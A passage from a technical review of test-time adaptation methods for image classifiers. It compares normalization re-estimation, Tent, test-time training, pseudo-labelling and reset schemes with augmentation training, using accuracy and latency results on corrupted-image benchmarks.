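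| What the method matches | All shifts | Most severe shift | Mildest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unadapted) | 29.5% | 3.8% | 78.5% |
| Means and variances, by re-estimation | 46.2% | 3.7% | 84.9% |
| Means and variances, by training | 51.8% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| Means and covariances, by training | 67.9% | 29.8% | 85.7% |
| Histograms, all layers at once | 74.4% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Histograms, bottom-up (BUFR) | 86.1% | 84.6% | 87.0% |

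Two statistics per feature are nearly enough to recover accuracy on the mildest shift but don't help on the most severe one. Richer statistics help overall, but the methods in the last two rows match the same histograms and still differ by 69 points on the severe shift. The order in which layers are trained evidently matters as much as the choice of statistics, perhaps because training every layer together damages later layers that still worked. Eastwood and colleagues also point out that matching each feature separately can't guarantee that the features relate to each other as they did before.

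Noisy estimates are much less of a problem with large batches. In the 2026 study, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 improved re-estimation by 0.3 points, averaged over six corruptions at severities 3 and 5.

Re-estimation can also lower accuracy. Burns and Steinhardt replaced the outer part of each CIFAR-10 picture with a black border, leaving a quarter of the area visible. Re-estimation lowered the network's accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5%, and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. A simple example using only the mean shows how this happens. Suppose a channel averages 4 on clean images, and a value above 4 in the middle of the picture indicates "frog" while a lower one indicates "dog". A black border sets half of the positions to 0, so the average falls to 2. Re-estimation compensates by raising every value by 2, including those in the middle, which the border had not changed. A dog that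 gave a value of 2 now gives 4, which is on the boundary between the two classes.

A similar mistake probably explains the harm in mild conditions. Burns and Steinhardt found that re-estimation lowered a Wide ResNet's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 92.8%. They traced the loss to random cropping. The training crops often included a strip of black padding, which affected the stored means and variances. Test images have no padding, so their statistics differ slightly even when they are uncorrupted, and re-estimation adjusts for the difference unnecessarily. A mild change in brightness does so little harm that this loss in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of re-estimation.

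The remedy is to measure the statistics on test images cropped as in training, and then classify the uncropped images. This restored clean accuracy to 94.8% and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.6% to 86.7%. About three points of unrecovered accuracy on that benchmark therefore came from comparing cropped images with uncropped ones. On ImageNet-C, however, the remedy lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%.

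A fixed augmentation-trained network avoids all of these problems because it keeps its stored statistics. It can also learn to handle local changes such as glass blur, since training adjusts all of its weights. The benefit depends on how closely the training alterations resemble the corruption. Re-estimating the network's statistics after training can bring the problem back. An AugMix network's stored values come from heavily altered pictures, which differ from test images even more than cropped ones do. This may partly explain why re-estimation raised the AugMix network's error on ten of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

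### A side task that pulls the wrong way

Test-time training depends on the side task's gradient pointing roughly the same way as the classification gradient, as Sun and colleagues' theorem requires. Joint training on both tasks doesn't guarantee this alignment. *MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) trained a 26-layer ResNet jointly on labels and on a side task adapted from BYOL. In BYOL, the network receives two altered views of the same image and learns to predict the features of one from those of the other. For each test image, *MT3* took one gradient step on the side task, classified the image and then reset the network.

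On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, test-time training lowered average accuracy from 74.0% to 73.5%, with drops on nine of the 15 corruptions. Most of the changes were no larger than the differences between training runs, but the drop on pixelated images, from 65.0% to 62.1%, was clearly larger. Taking ten steps instead of one lowered the average further. Sun and colleagues had gained about two points in the same one-image setting with rotation as the side task, so how well joint training prepares a network for test-time training seems to depend on the side task.

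Osowiechi and colleagues saw a related problem with TTTFlow, which adjusts the early layers until the features look probable under the clean training data. On most corruptions, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then levelled off, but on snow it fell with more steps. TTTFlow resets after every batch, so the errors can't have built up over the stream and must come from optimizing the objective for too many steps on a single batch. On elastic transformation, even the best number of steps left accuracy at 72.2%, below the unadapted network's 77.0%.

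Adaptation may leave accuracy unrecovered because its objective is to make an image's features more probable. The most probable features are near the peak of the training distribution, and an image can move towards the peak without moving towards its own class. Osowiechi and colleagues plotted the adapted features and found that some images from different classes collapsed onto the same point, which they think may result from taking too many steps.

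Bartler and colleagues' answer is to make adaptation part of the original training. Their method, also called MT3, uses meta-learning, which here means training the network so that a later update will help it. Let θ be the network's parameters, Lₛ the side loss and Lₘ the classification loss. For each small batch of training images, MT3 does the following:

1. It applies the same random blur, noise, brightness change and flip to the whole batch, to imitate a shift.
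2. It takes one step on the side task alone, φ = θ − α∇Lₛ(θ).
3. It measures the classification loss of the *updated* network, Lₘ(φ), using the true labels, and adds a small multiple of the side loss.
4. It changes the original parameters θ so that this total would have been lower.

For a small step, Lₘ(φ) is roughly Lₘ(θ) − α gₘ·gₛ, where gₘ and gₛ are the gradients of the two losses. Minimizing Lₘ(φ) therefore means lowering the classification loss before the update and increasing gₘ·gₛ. MT3 thus trains the gradients to align, which joint training does not explicitly do.

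After meta-training, adaptation helped with every corruption and raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 75.6%. But the meta-trained network started 2.6 points below the jointly trained one, so more than half of the 4.2-point gain only made up for the worse start. The adapted meta-trained network was 1.6 points more accurate than the unadapted jointly trained network on CIFAR-10-C and 0.9 points more accurate on CIFAR-100-C.

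Most of the improvement in this experiment required no adaptation. An ordinary network scored 64.3%, and joint training with the side task and image alterations raised that to 74.0%. On Gaussian noise, the jointly trained network scored higher without adaptation than MT3 did, by 71.7% to 69.9%. Some of this improvement comes from alterations that overlap with the test corruptions, and Bartler and colleagues advise caution about the results for noise and brightness.

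Augmentation training largely avoids the conflict because the true labels are available throughout, whereas test-time training has only the side task to learn from at prediction time. In 2026, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* still recommended test-time training mainly when the developer can prepare the network in advance and find a side task relevant to the main one.

### Predictions that reinforce their own mistakes

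Tent and pseudo-labelling have no side task, but they strengthen the network's own predictions, including the wrong ones. An update that makes "frog" more likely for a noisy image of a dog does the same for other images with similar features, so the network mislabels more images as frogs in the next batch and learns from those errors too. Su and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

Training on a network's own predictions does the most damage when few of them are right at the start. The ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues adapted to ImageNet-A, where all its first predictions were wrong, only reached chance accuracy. Degraded images can cause the same problem. On Eastwood and colleagues' most severe character shift, pseudo-labelling lowered accuracy from 3.8% to 2.7%. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy grew to 97 percentage points, which means it was almost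 certain of nearly every answer even though almost all were wrong. BUFR, which matches features and uses no predictions as labels, reached 84.6% on the same images.

The problem also appears on ordinary benchmark corruptions. In Su and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, Tent did worse than re-estimation alone on three of the corruptions with the highest error:

| Corruption | Unadapted error | Re-estimated | Tent | Plain self-training | TTAC++ |
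|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 97.3% | 83.3% | 84.9% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Shot noise | 96.7% | 82.6% | 84.2% | 88.7% | 57.3% |
| Glass blur | 90.5% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 62.2% |

Self-training, which here means learning from confident pseudo-labels on altered copies of the images, did worse on glass blur than no adaptation. On another blurred stream, both Tent and self-training improved at first, then deteriorated after 10,000 to 20,000 images.

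Tent usually does better than these figures suggest. Su and colleagues let every method train repeatedly on a queue of recent images, whereas Niu and colleagues ran Tent in the usual way and got an error of only 71.6% on the same Gaussian noise. The difference still supports the explanation, because extra training helps if the network's predictions are mostly correct and hurts if it is training on its own errors.

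Whether adaptation helps depends on more than the model's starting accuracy. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10-C, Tent raised the error on Gaussian noise from 24.5% to 61.0%, while SHOT, which encourages predictions to spread over all the classes, cut it to 11.7%. Wrong predictions probably do more harm when they all favour one class than when they are scattered over many, because the effects of scattered errors partly cancel out. When Rusak and colleagues adapted networks to infographics, the error of their strongest network rose from 77.9% to 94.3%, while that of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 89.6% to 85.1%.

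Confidence becomes a less reliable indicator of accuracy as adaptation continues. Rusak and colleagues found that the average gap between the two on ImageNet-C at severity 5 grew from 2.9 to 18.7 percentage points. A filter that keeps only confident predictions will therefore let through more wrong ones than it did at the start.

Filtering pseudo-labels can still help considerably. TTAC++ checks that the probability of an image's predicted label is high and has not fallen over repeated visits. On CIFAR-10-C, pulling test features towards the stored classes gave an error of 14.3% without these checks and 11.3% with them. By that measure, wrong pseudo-labels added about three percentage points of error.

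Augmentation training almost entirely avoids the problem of wrong pseudo-labels, because the label of an altered training photograph is known. If AugMix alters a picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a frog, the loss still trains the network to answer "dog". A network trained with augmentation should also produce fewer wrong pseudo-labels if it later adapts at test time.

### Images that arrive before adaptation has taken effect

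An online method's reported accuracy includes the first images, which it classifies before it has learned much from the stream. Suppose a network's accuracy starts at 56%, rises steadily to 82% over the first 2,000 images and then stays there. Its average accuracy is 79.4% over a stream of 10,000 images and 81.5% over one of 50,000. The method would therefore score about two points lower on a 10,000-image CIFAR-10-C stream than on the longer one, although it had learned equally well on both.

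How much a slow start matters depends on the method. Re-estimating normalization statistics helps almost immediately. Tent's first batch benefits from this too, so only the gain from Tent's own updates is delayed. Test-time training on a side task may have to learn nearly everything from the test stream.

Su and colleagues compared methods that label each image on arrival with versions that first go over the whole test set several times. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50:

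| Method | Labels images on arrival | Adapts on the full set first |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| SHOT | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| TTT++ | 13.0% | 9.8% |
| TTAC++ | 9.8% | 7.2% |

The full-set versions of Tent, TTT++ and TTAC++ are better than their online versions by 1.7 to 3.2 points. The gap only roughly measures the effect of the slow start, because the full-set versions also train more, going over the images several times. SHOT's full-set version is slightly worse, which suggests that more training doesn't always help.

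The 2026 study tested Tent more cleanly with a long stream in which two corruptions returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, without resetting the network. On Gaussian noise, Tent scored 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second, while re-estimation scored 72.5% both times. On motion blur, Tent improved by less than 0.2 points. Tent had evidently not fully adapted to the noise the first time, but the 2-point gain was small compared with the 13.4 points that Tent leaves unrecovered at severity 5.

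Larger batches can make the delay worse because the model gets fewer updates over the same number of images. When the 2026 study raised the batch size from 128 to 512, Tent's average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.8%, while re-estimation improved slightly. The study didn't vary the number of updates separately, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

A network trained with augmentation has no such delay because it finishes learning before deployment. An online method can shorten the delay by keeping a queue of recent images, if it learns from them reliably. On snowy CIFAR-10-C images, TTAC++ had an error of 11.2% when it trained only on the current batch. Training once on a queue of 4,096 recent images after each batch lowered the error to 10.3%, and training on the queue four times lowered it to 8.8%. Tent's error was 13.5% without the queue, 13.4% with one round of training on it, and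 13.9% with four.

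## What happens when the test stream is difficult, and what does each route cost?

Real image streams are often harder to adapt to than the usual test streams. A camera may deliver one picture at a time, motion blur may come and go during fog, and a camera above a car park may record little but cars for hours. These conditions don't affect a fixed model trained with augmentation, but they can make adaptation fail badly. Adaptation also takes extra computation for as long as the model is in use.

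### Small batches and mixed corruptions

Re-estimation and Tent rely on the current batch's statistics, which can be misleading when the batch is small or mixes corruptions. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2, but its mean is 5 on foggy images and −1 on noisy ones. A batch that is half foggy and half noisy then has a mean of 2, the same as the stored mean, so re-estimation doesn't correct the shift in either group. If the batch is a single image, the mean depends on the image's content as well as its corruption.

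Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested how much of the trouble comes from batch normalisation. They compared a batch-norm ResNet-50 with two networks whose statistics don't depend on the rest of the batch, a group-norm ResNet-50 and a layer-norm ViT-Base. The test images came from ImageNet-C at severity 5, either one at a time, with all 15 corruptions shuffled together, or in class order. The table gives average accuracy, including that of SAR, the method the paper proposes:

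| Network and method | Single images | Mixed corruptions | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm, unadapted | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| with Tent | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| with EATA | 0.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, group norm, unadapted | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| with Tent | 21.5% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| with EATA | 36.5% | 38.1% | 31.6% |
| with SAR | 34.5% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
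| ViT-Base, layer norm, unadapted | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| with Tent | 47.7% | 16.5% | 47.3% |
| with EATA | 46.6% | 55.7% | 49.9% |
| with SAR | 56.3% | 57.1% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 classes, chance accuracy is 0.1%. Tent ruined the batch-norm network's accuracy on all three streams, and EATA ruined it on two. Both methods did better on the other networks, although Tent still made the group-norm ResNet worse on all three streams. The results also depended on corruption severity. On mixed corruptions at severity 3, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%.

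Batch normalisation can work on single images. Schneider and colleagues improved a ResNet-50 by adapting it to one image at a time while giving most of the weight to the stored statistics, which Tent discards. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, test-time training also worked with small batches, even on the batch-norm network, because it makes its own batch from altered copies of each image. But on the transformer, its results varied widely with the order of the images.

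Tent's failures on the group-norm network have a different cause. Under heavy Gaussian noise, the network gradually began to give every image the same label. As this happened, the gradients suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero. Niu and colleagues blame a small number of noisy images with very large gradients. Capping the gradients directly did not work well, because the right cap depends on the network and the corruption. SAR, short for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation, does the following instead:

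1. It skips images whose entropy is above 0.4 × ln 1000, the same limit as EATA's. This removes many of the large gradients.
2. It finds the small change to the trainable weights that would raise the entropy most, computes the gradient at those changed weights, and applies it to the original ones. This steers the network towards a flat minimum, where a bad update does less damage.
3. It tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the original weights if the average falls very low, since a collapsed network is almost certain of every answer.

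With images in class order, plain entropy minimisation gave the transformer 47.6% accuracy. The filter raised this to 53.1%, the flat-minimum step to 54.5% and the recovery step to 58.2%. The recovery step helped only on snow and frost, but by a large margin, raising accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1%.

Because images in a stream share statistics and weight updates, a harmful input can change the predictions for other images too.

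### A changing mix of classes

A batch from one class skews the normalisation statistics even when the images are uncorrupted. Suppose a channel gives values of 3.5 or 4.5 for frogs and −0.5 or 0.5 for dogs. Over equal numbers of both, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.06. Normalising with these stored values maps the frogs to 0.73 and 1.21 and the dogs to −1.21 and −0.73, so the sign separates the two classes.

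Now a batch arrives that contains only frogs. The channel's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so re-estimation changes the frogs' values to −1 and 1. Half of the frogs now give the next layer a value typical of dogs. The channel's high average came from the frogs, but re-estimation subtracted it as if it came from a corruption.

Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, where the unadapted network needs no correction. They drew the test stream so that a few classes dominated at any time. Under the strongest label shift, re-estimation raised the error from 7.8% to 77.8%. Even under the mildest shift they tried, the error rose from 6.5% to 18.2%. They also tested CIFAR-10-C with images of the same class arriving close together, as they would in a video. The table gives errors:

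| Method | Clean CIFAR-10, strong label shift | CIFAR-10-C, correlated stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.8% | 44.3% |
| Re-estimation | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Tent, online | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| SHOT, online | 39.1% | 51.2% |
| Test-time training, online | 9.0% | 29.7% |
| NOTE, online | 9.0% | 25.7% |
| MEMO, episodic | 0.1% | 12.7% |

NOTE, a method built for correlated streams, uses statistics from individual images to reduce the influence of neighbouring images. NOTE and test-time training slightly hurt performance on the clean images but greatly improved it on the corrupted ones.

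MEMO's results in Zhao and colleagues' tests look too high. Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to choose the number of steps, which can favour a network that gives every image the same label when nearly all the images in a batch share a class. Niu and colleagues did not choose steps this way, and in their tests MEMO raised the batch-norm ResNet-50's accuracy only from 18.0% to 24.0% on images in class order.

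### Choosing settings without labels

Adaptation can also fail on an easy stream if its settings are wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, using five learning rates and one to five update steps per batch. The accuracies were:

| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
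| 0.001 | 69.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| 0.005 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 62.3% | 38.5% | 38.7% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 14.5% | 19.4% |

A bad choice of learning rate and number of steps does up to 59.2 points worse than the best one, and up to 64.4 points worse with SHOT. More steps help at low learning rates and do harm at high ones, so the two settings have to be chosen together.

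The choice isn't easy even with the true labels. When Zhao and colleagues applied their label-based selection to SHOT without resetting the network between batches, accuracy improved for the first few batches and then fell quickly. The best weights for one batch can fit it so closely that they are a poor starting point for the next.

For their main benchmark, they therefore also searched over learning rates and numbers of steps. The errors below show roughly the best that each method could do:

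| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10.1 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3% | 68.7% | 82.4% | 12.8% | 39.5% |
| Re-estimation | 27.5% | 56.5% | 72.3% | 19.0% | 27.6% |
| Tent, online | 21.7% | 49.9% | 61.9% | 17.9% | 22.7% |
| SHOT, online | 21.0% | 46.8% | 62.4% | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| SAR, online | 21.9% | 49.7% | 59.1% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Test-time training, online | 20.0% | 51.9% | not run | 13.5% | 26.6% |
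| MEMO, episodic | 38.1% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 10.8% | 39.4% |
| MEMO, online | 85.2% | 96.3% | 99.4% | 14.2% | 75.5% |

No method is best on every dataset. On the uncorrupted photographs of CIFAR-10.1, every online method in the table made the network worse. MEMO improved the network on all five datasets when it reset the network after each update. Without resets, it failed on four datasets and made the network slightly worse on the fifth. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

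Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, asked how well people could choose settings without test labels. They ran each method with 8 to 16 combinations of settings and picked one by various rules. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted network scored 18.0%:

| Rule for choosing settings | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
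|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy, using all test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| Highest accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 23.6% |
| Highest accuracy on clean images after adaptation | 28.0% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
| Best settings on another benchmark | 31.1% | 14.6% | 28.7% | 23.9% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 29.8% | 23.4% | 31.2% | 24.4% |
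| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 22.6% |

EATA is the best of the four methods when its settings are chosen using all the labels, but with settings from another benchmark it does worse than no adaptation. Choosing settings by lowest entropy works very badly for the three online methods, because it tends to select collapsed networks. MEMO is the least sensitive to its settings, since it resets after every image and bad updates can't build up.

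Settings chosen using a hundred labelled images usually came within a point of the best settings, although EATA on ImageNet-C fell almost four points short. It is probably worth labelling a hundred images from the new conditions, where possible, before turning on adaptation. Good settings may still stop working as the stream gets longer. On the ordinary CIFAR-100-C stream, Tent's scores with settings taken from another benchmark and with the best settings differed by less than a point. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream ten times, Tent scored 28.7% with the borrowed settings and 60.4% with the best ones.

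### Long streams and resets

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. The usual test for collapse ran the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another, but its 750,000 images turned out to be too few. The paper's benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), uses streams of 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one gradually strengthens as the other fades. Press and colleagues adjusted the strengths to keep the unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy roughly constant, at 34%, 17% or 2%, so any large drop during the stream comes from adaptation.

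| Method | 15 corruptions in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its anti-forgetting penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

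Re-estimation didn't collapse, because it changes no weights and starts afresh with every batch. CoTTA, which trains a student network on a slowly changing teacher's predictions, did fairly well on the shorter stream but collapsed on CCC. EATA without its penalty also collapsed on the two harder versions of CCC. The full EATA avoided collapse with the ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer its accuracy fell to 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the unadapted model's 42.0%.

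RDumb is EATA without the penalty, plus a return to the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Resetting works because the model adapts faster than it collapses. On the held-out corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so each reset causes only a short dip. The interval isn't critical if it is long enough. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when changes in its predictions suggest that the stream has drifted, and reports a gain of two to three points over fixed resets on CCC-Medium.

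Resets also work with networks trained with augmentation. On CCC-Medium, an AugMix-trained ResNet-50 had 27.9% accuracy without adaptation, the same as the ordinary network with re-estimation. RDumb raised the AugMix network to 47.0% and the ordinary one to 38.9%.

A reset also discards what the model has learned about fog, even if the fog returns an hour later. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey from July 2026, describes newer tests in which conditions recur, sometimes in an unpredictable order. Ideally, a model would recognise a returning condition and reuse its earlier adaptation. The potential benefit depends on how long adaptation takes. If 200 steps are enough, as on the held-out corruptions, relearning takes up little of a foggy period that lasts for hours but much of one that lasts for a minute. Very short episodes may end before adaptation helps, and updates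 for one condition can harm performance in the next.

The survey also compares methods on the standard sequence of 15 corruptions at severity 5, without resets. The errors are:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 82.0% |
| Re-estimation | 20.4% | 65.2% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 62.5% |
| EATA | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 56.2% |
| RMT | 13.9% | 54.8% |

RMT, another teacher-student method, uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. It has the lowest error among the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10-C and among all the listed methods on ImageNet-C. But according to the survey, the corruptions and their order never change, and RMT's strong result on CIFAR-10-C is partly due to large, well-shuffled batches of 200 images.

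The length of the stream can also change the result. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error of 62.5% is well below the unadapted 82.0%, but in Press and colleagues' experiment its error was 84.4% (15.6% accuracy). The survey describes a protocol with 5,000 images per corruption, while Press and colleagues used 50,000, which probably explains much of the difference. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the sequence.

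### Training once or paying at every prediction

Augmentation lengthens training, by 27% for PRIME and almost threefold for the slowest methods, but it doesn't slow prediction.

Tent adds a backward pass for every batch. In *Tempora* (2026), an unadapted ResNet-50 took 38.7 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images, and Tent took 97.1. If ordinary training takes 100 hours on this hardware and augmentation adds 27, Tent's extra 0.9 milliseconds per image would add up to the same 27 hours after about 107 million images. A camera recording 30 frames a second would produce that many in 41 days. Augmentation therefore soon takes less total computing time in a busy system, but a system that labels a few thousand images a day may never reach that point.

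Methods that work on one image at a time are far slower. Niu and colleagues timed several methods on 50,000 images with a group-norm ResNet-50. Tent, EATA and SAR each took just under two minutes, while test-time training took an hour, MEMO took 15.6 hours and the diffusion method DDA took 40.6 hours. Methods that use a backward pass also need more memory, because they have to keep intermediate activations that ordinary prediction can discard. Teacher-student methods need roughly twice the memory because they hold two networks.

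Most experiments make the stream wait until adaptation has finished. *Tempora* instead applies time limits. In its strictest test with hard deadlines, batches arrive about as fast as the unadapted network can process them, and any batch that arrives while the model is busy may go unanswered. The table gives averages over the 15 corruptions at severity 5, with missed batches counted as wrong in the last column:

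| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy, no time limit | Batches answered | Accuracy under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| Re-estimation | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 97% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 41% | 16.6% |
| EATA without its penalty | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 41% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 25% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 21% | 7.8% |

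CMF, a gradient-based method from 2024, is the most accurate method when there is no time limit, but under a time limit its accuracy falls well below that of the unadapted network. Re-estimation keeps nearly all of its own accuracy gain under the limit. *Tempora* did not test an augmentation-trained network, but one with the same architecture would also need only 38.7 milliseconds per batch and would miss no batches.

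Tent delays the prediction for the current batch by only about a millisecond, but its update then takes another 56 milliseconds. If the next batch arrives after the update finishes, the update doesn't delay it. With four times as much time between batches, the ranking was almost the same as without a time limit, but the same hardware could serve only about 13 video cameras instead of 53.

*Tempora* ran 240 such tests, combining 16 time limits with the 15 corruptions. Some had hard deadlines, some gave less credit for slow answers, and others capped the total extra computation. Without a time limit, CMF was best on 10 of the 15 corruptions, but it won only 29 of the timed tests and did worse than no adaptation in 79. EATA without its penalty won none of the untimed comparisons but 103 of the timed ones. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the winners changed again because gradient-based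 methods run less efficiently on its processor.

Adapting briefly and then freezing the network can save computation, but it can also sharply reduce accuracy. When *Tempora* allowed one second of extra computation per corruption, the gradient-based methods used it up early in the stream. All but one then fell to 0.1% accuracy, because the frozen networks relied on running averages of statistics from too few batches. The exception, a version of SHOT, kept the statistics from the original training, and its accuracy stayed at 32.2%.
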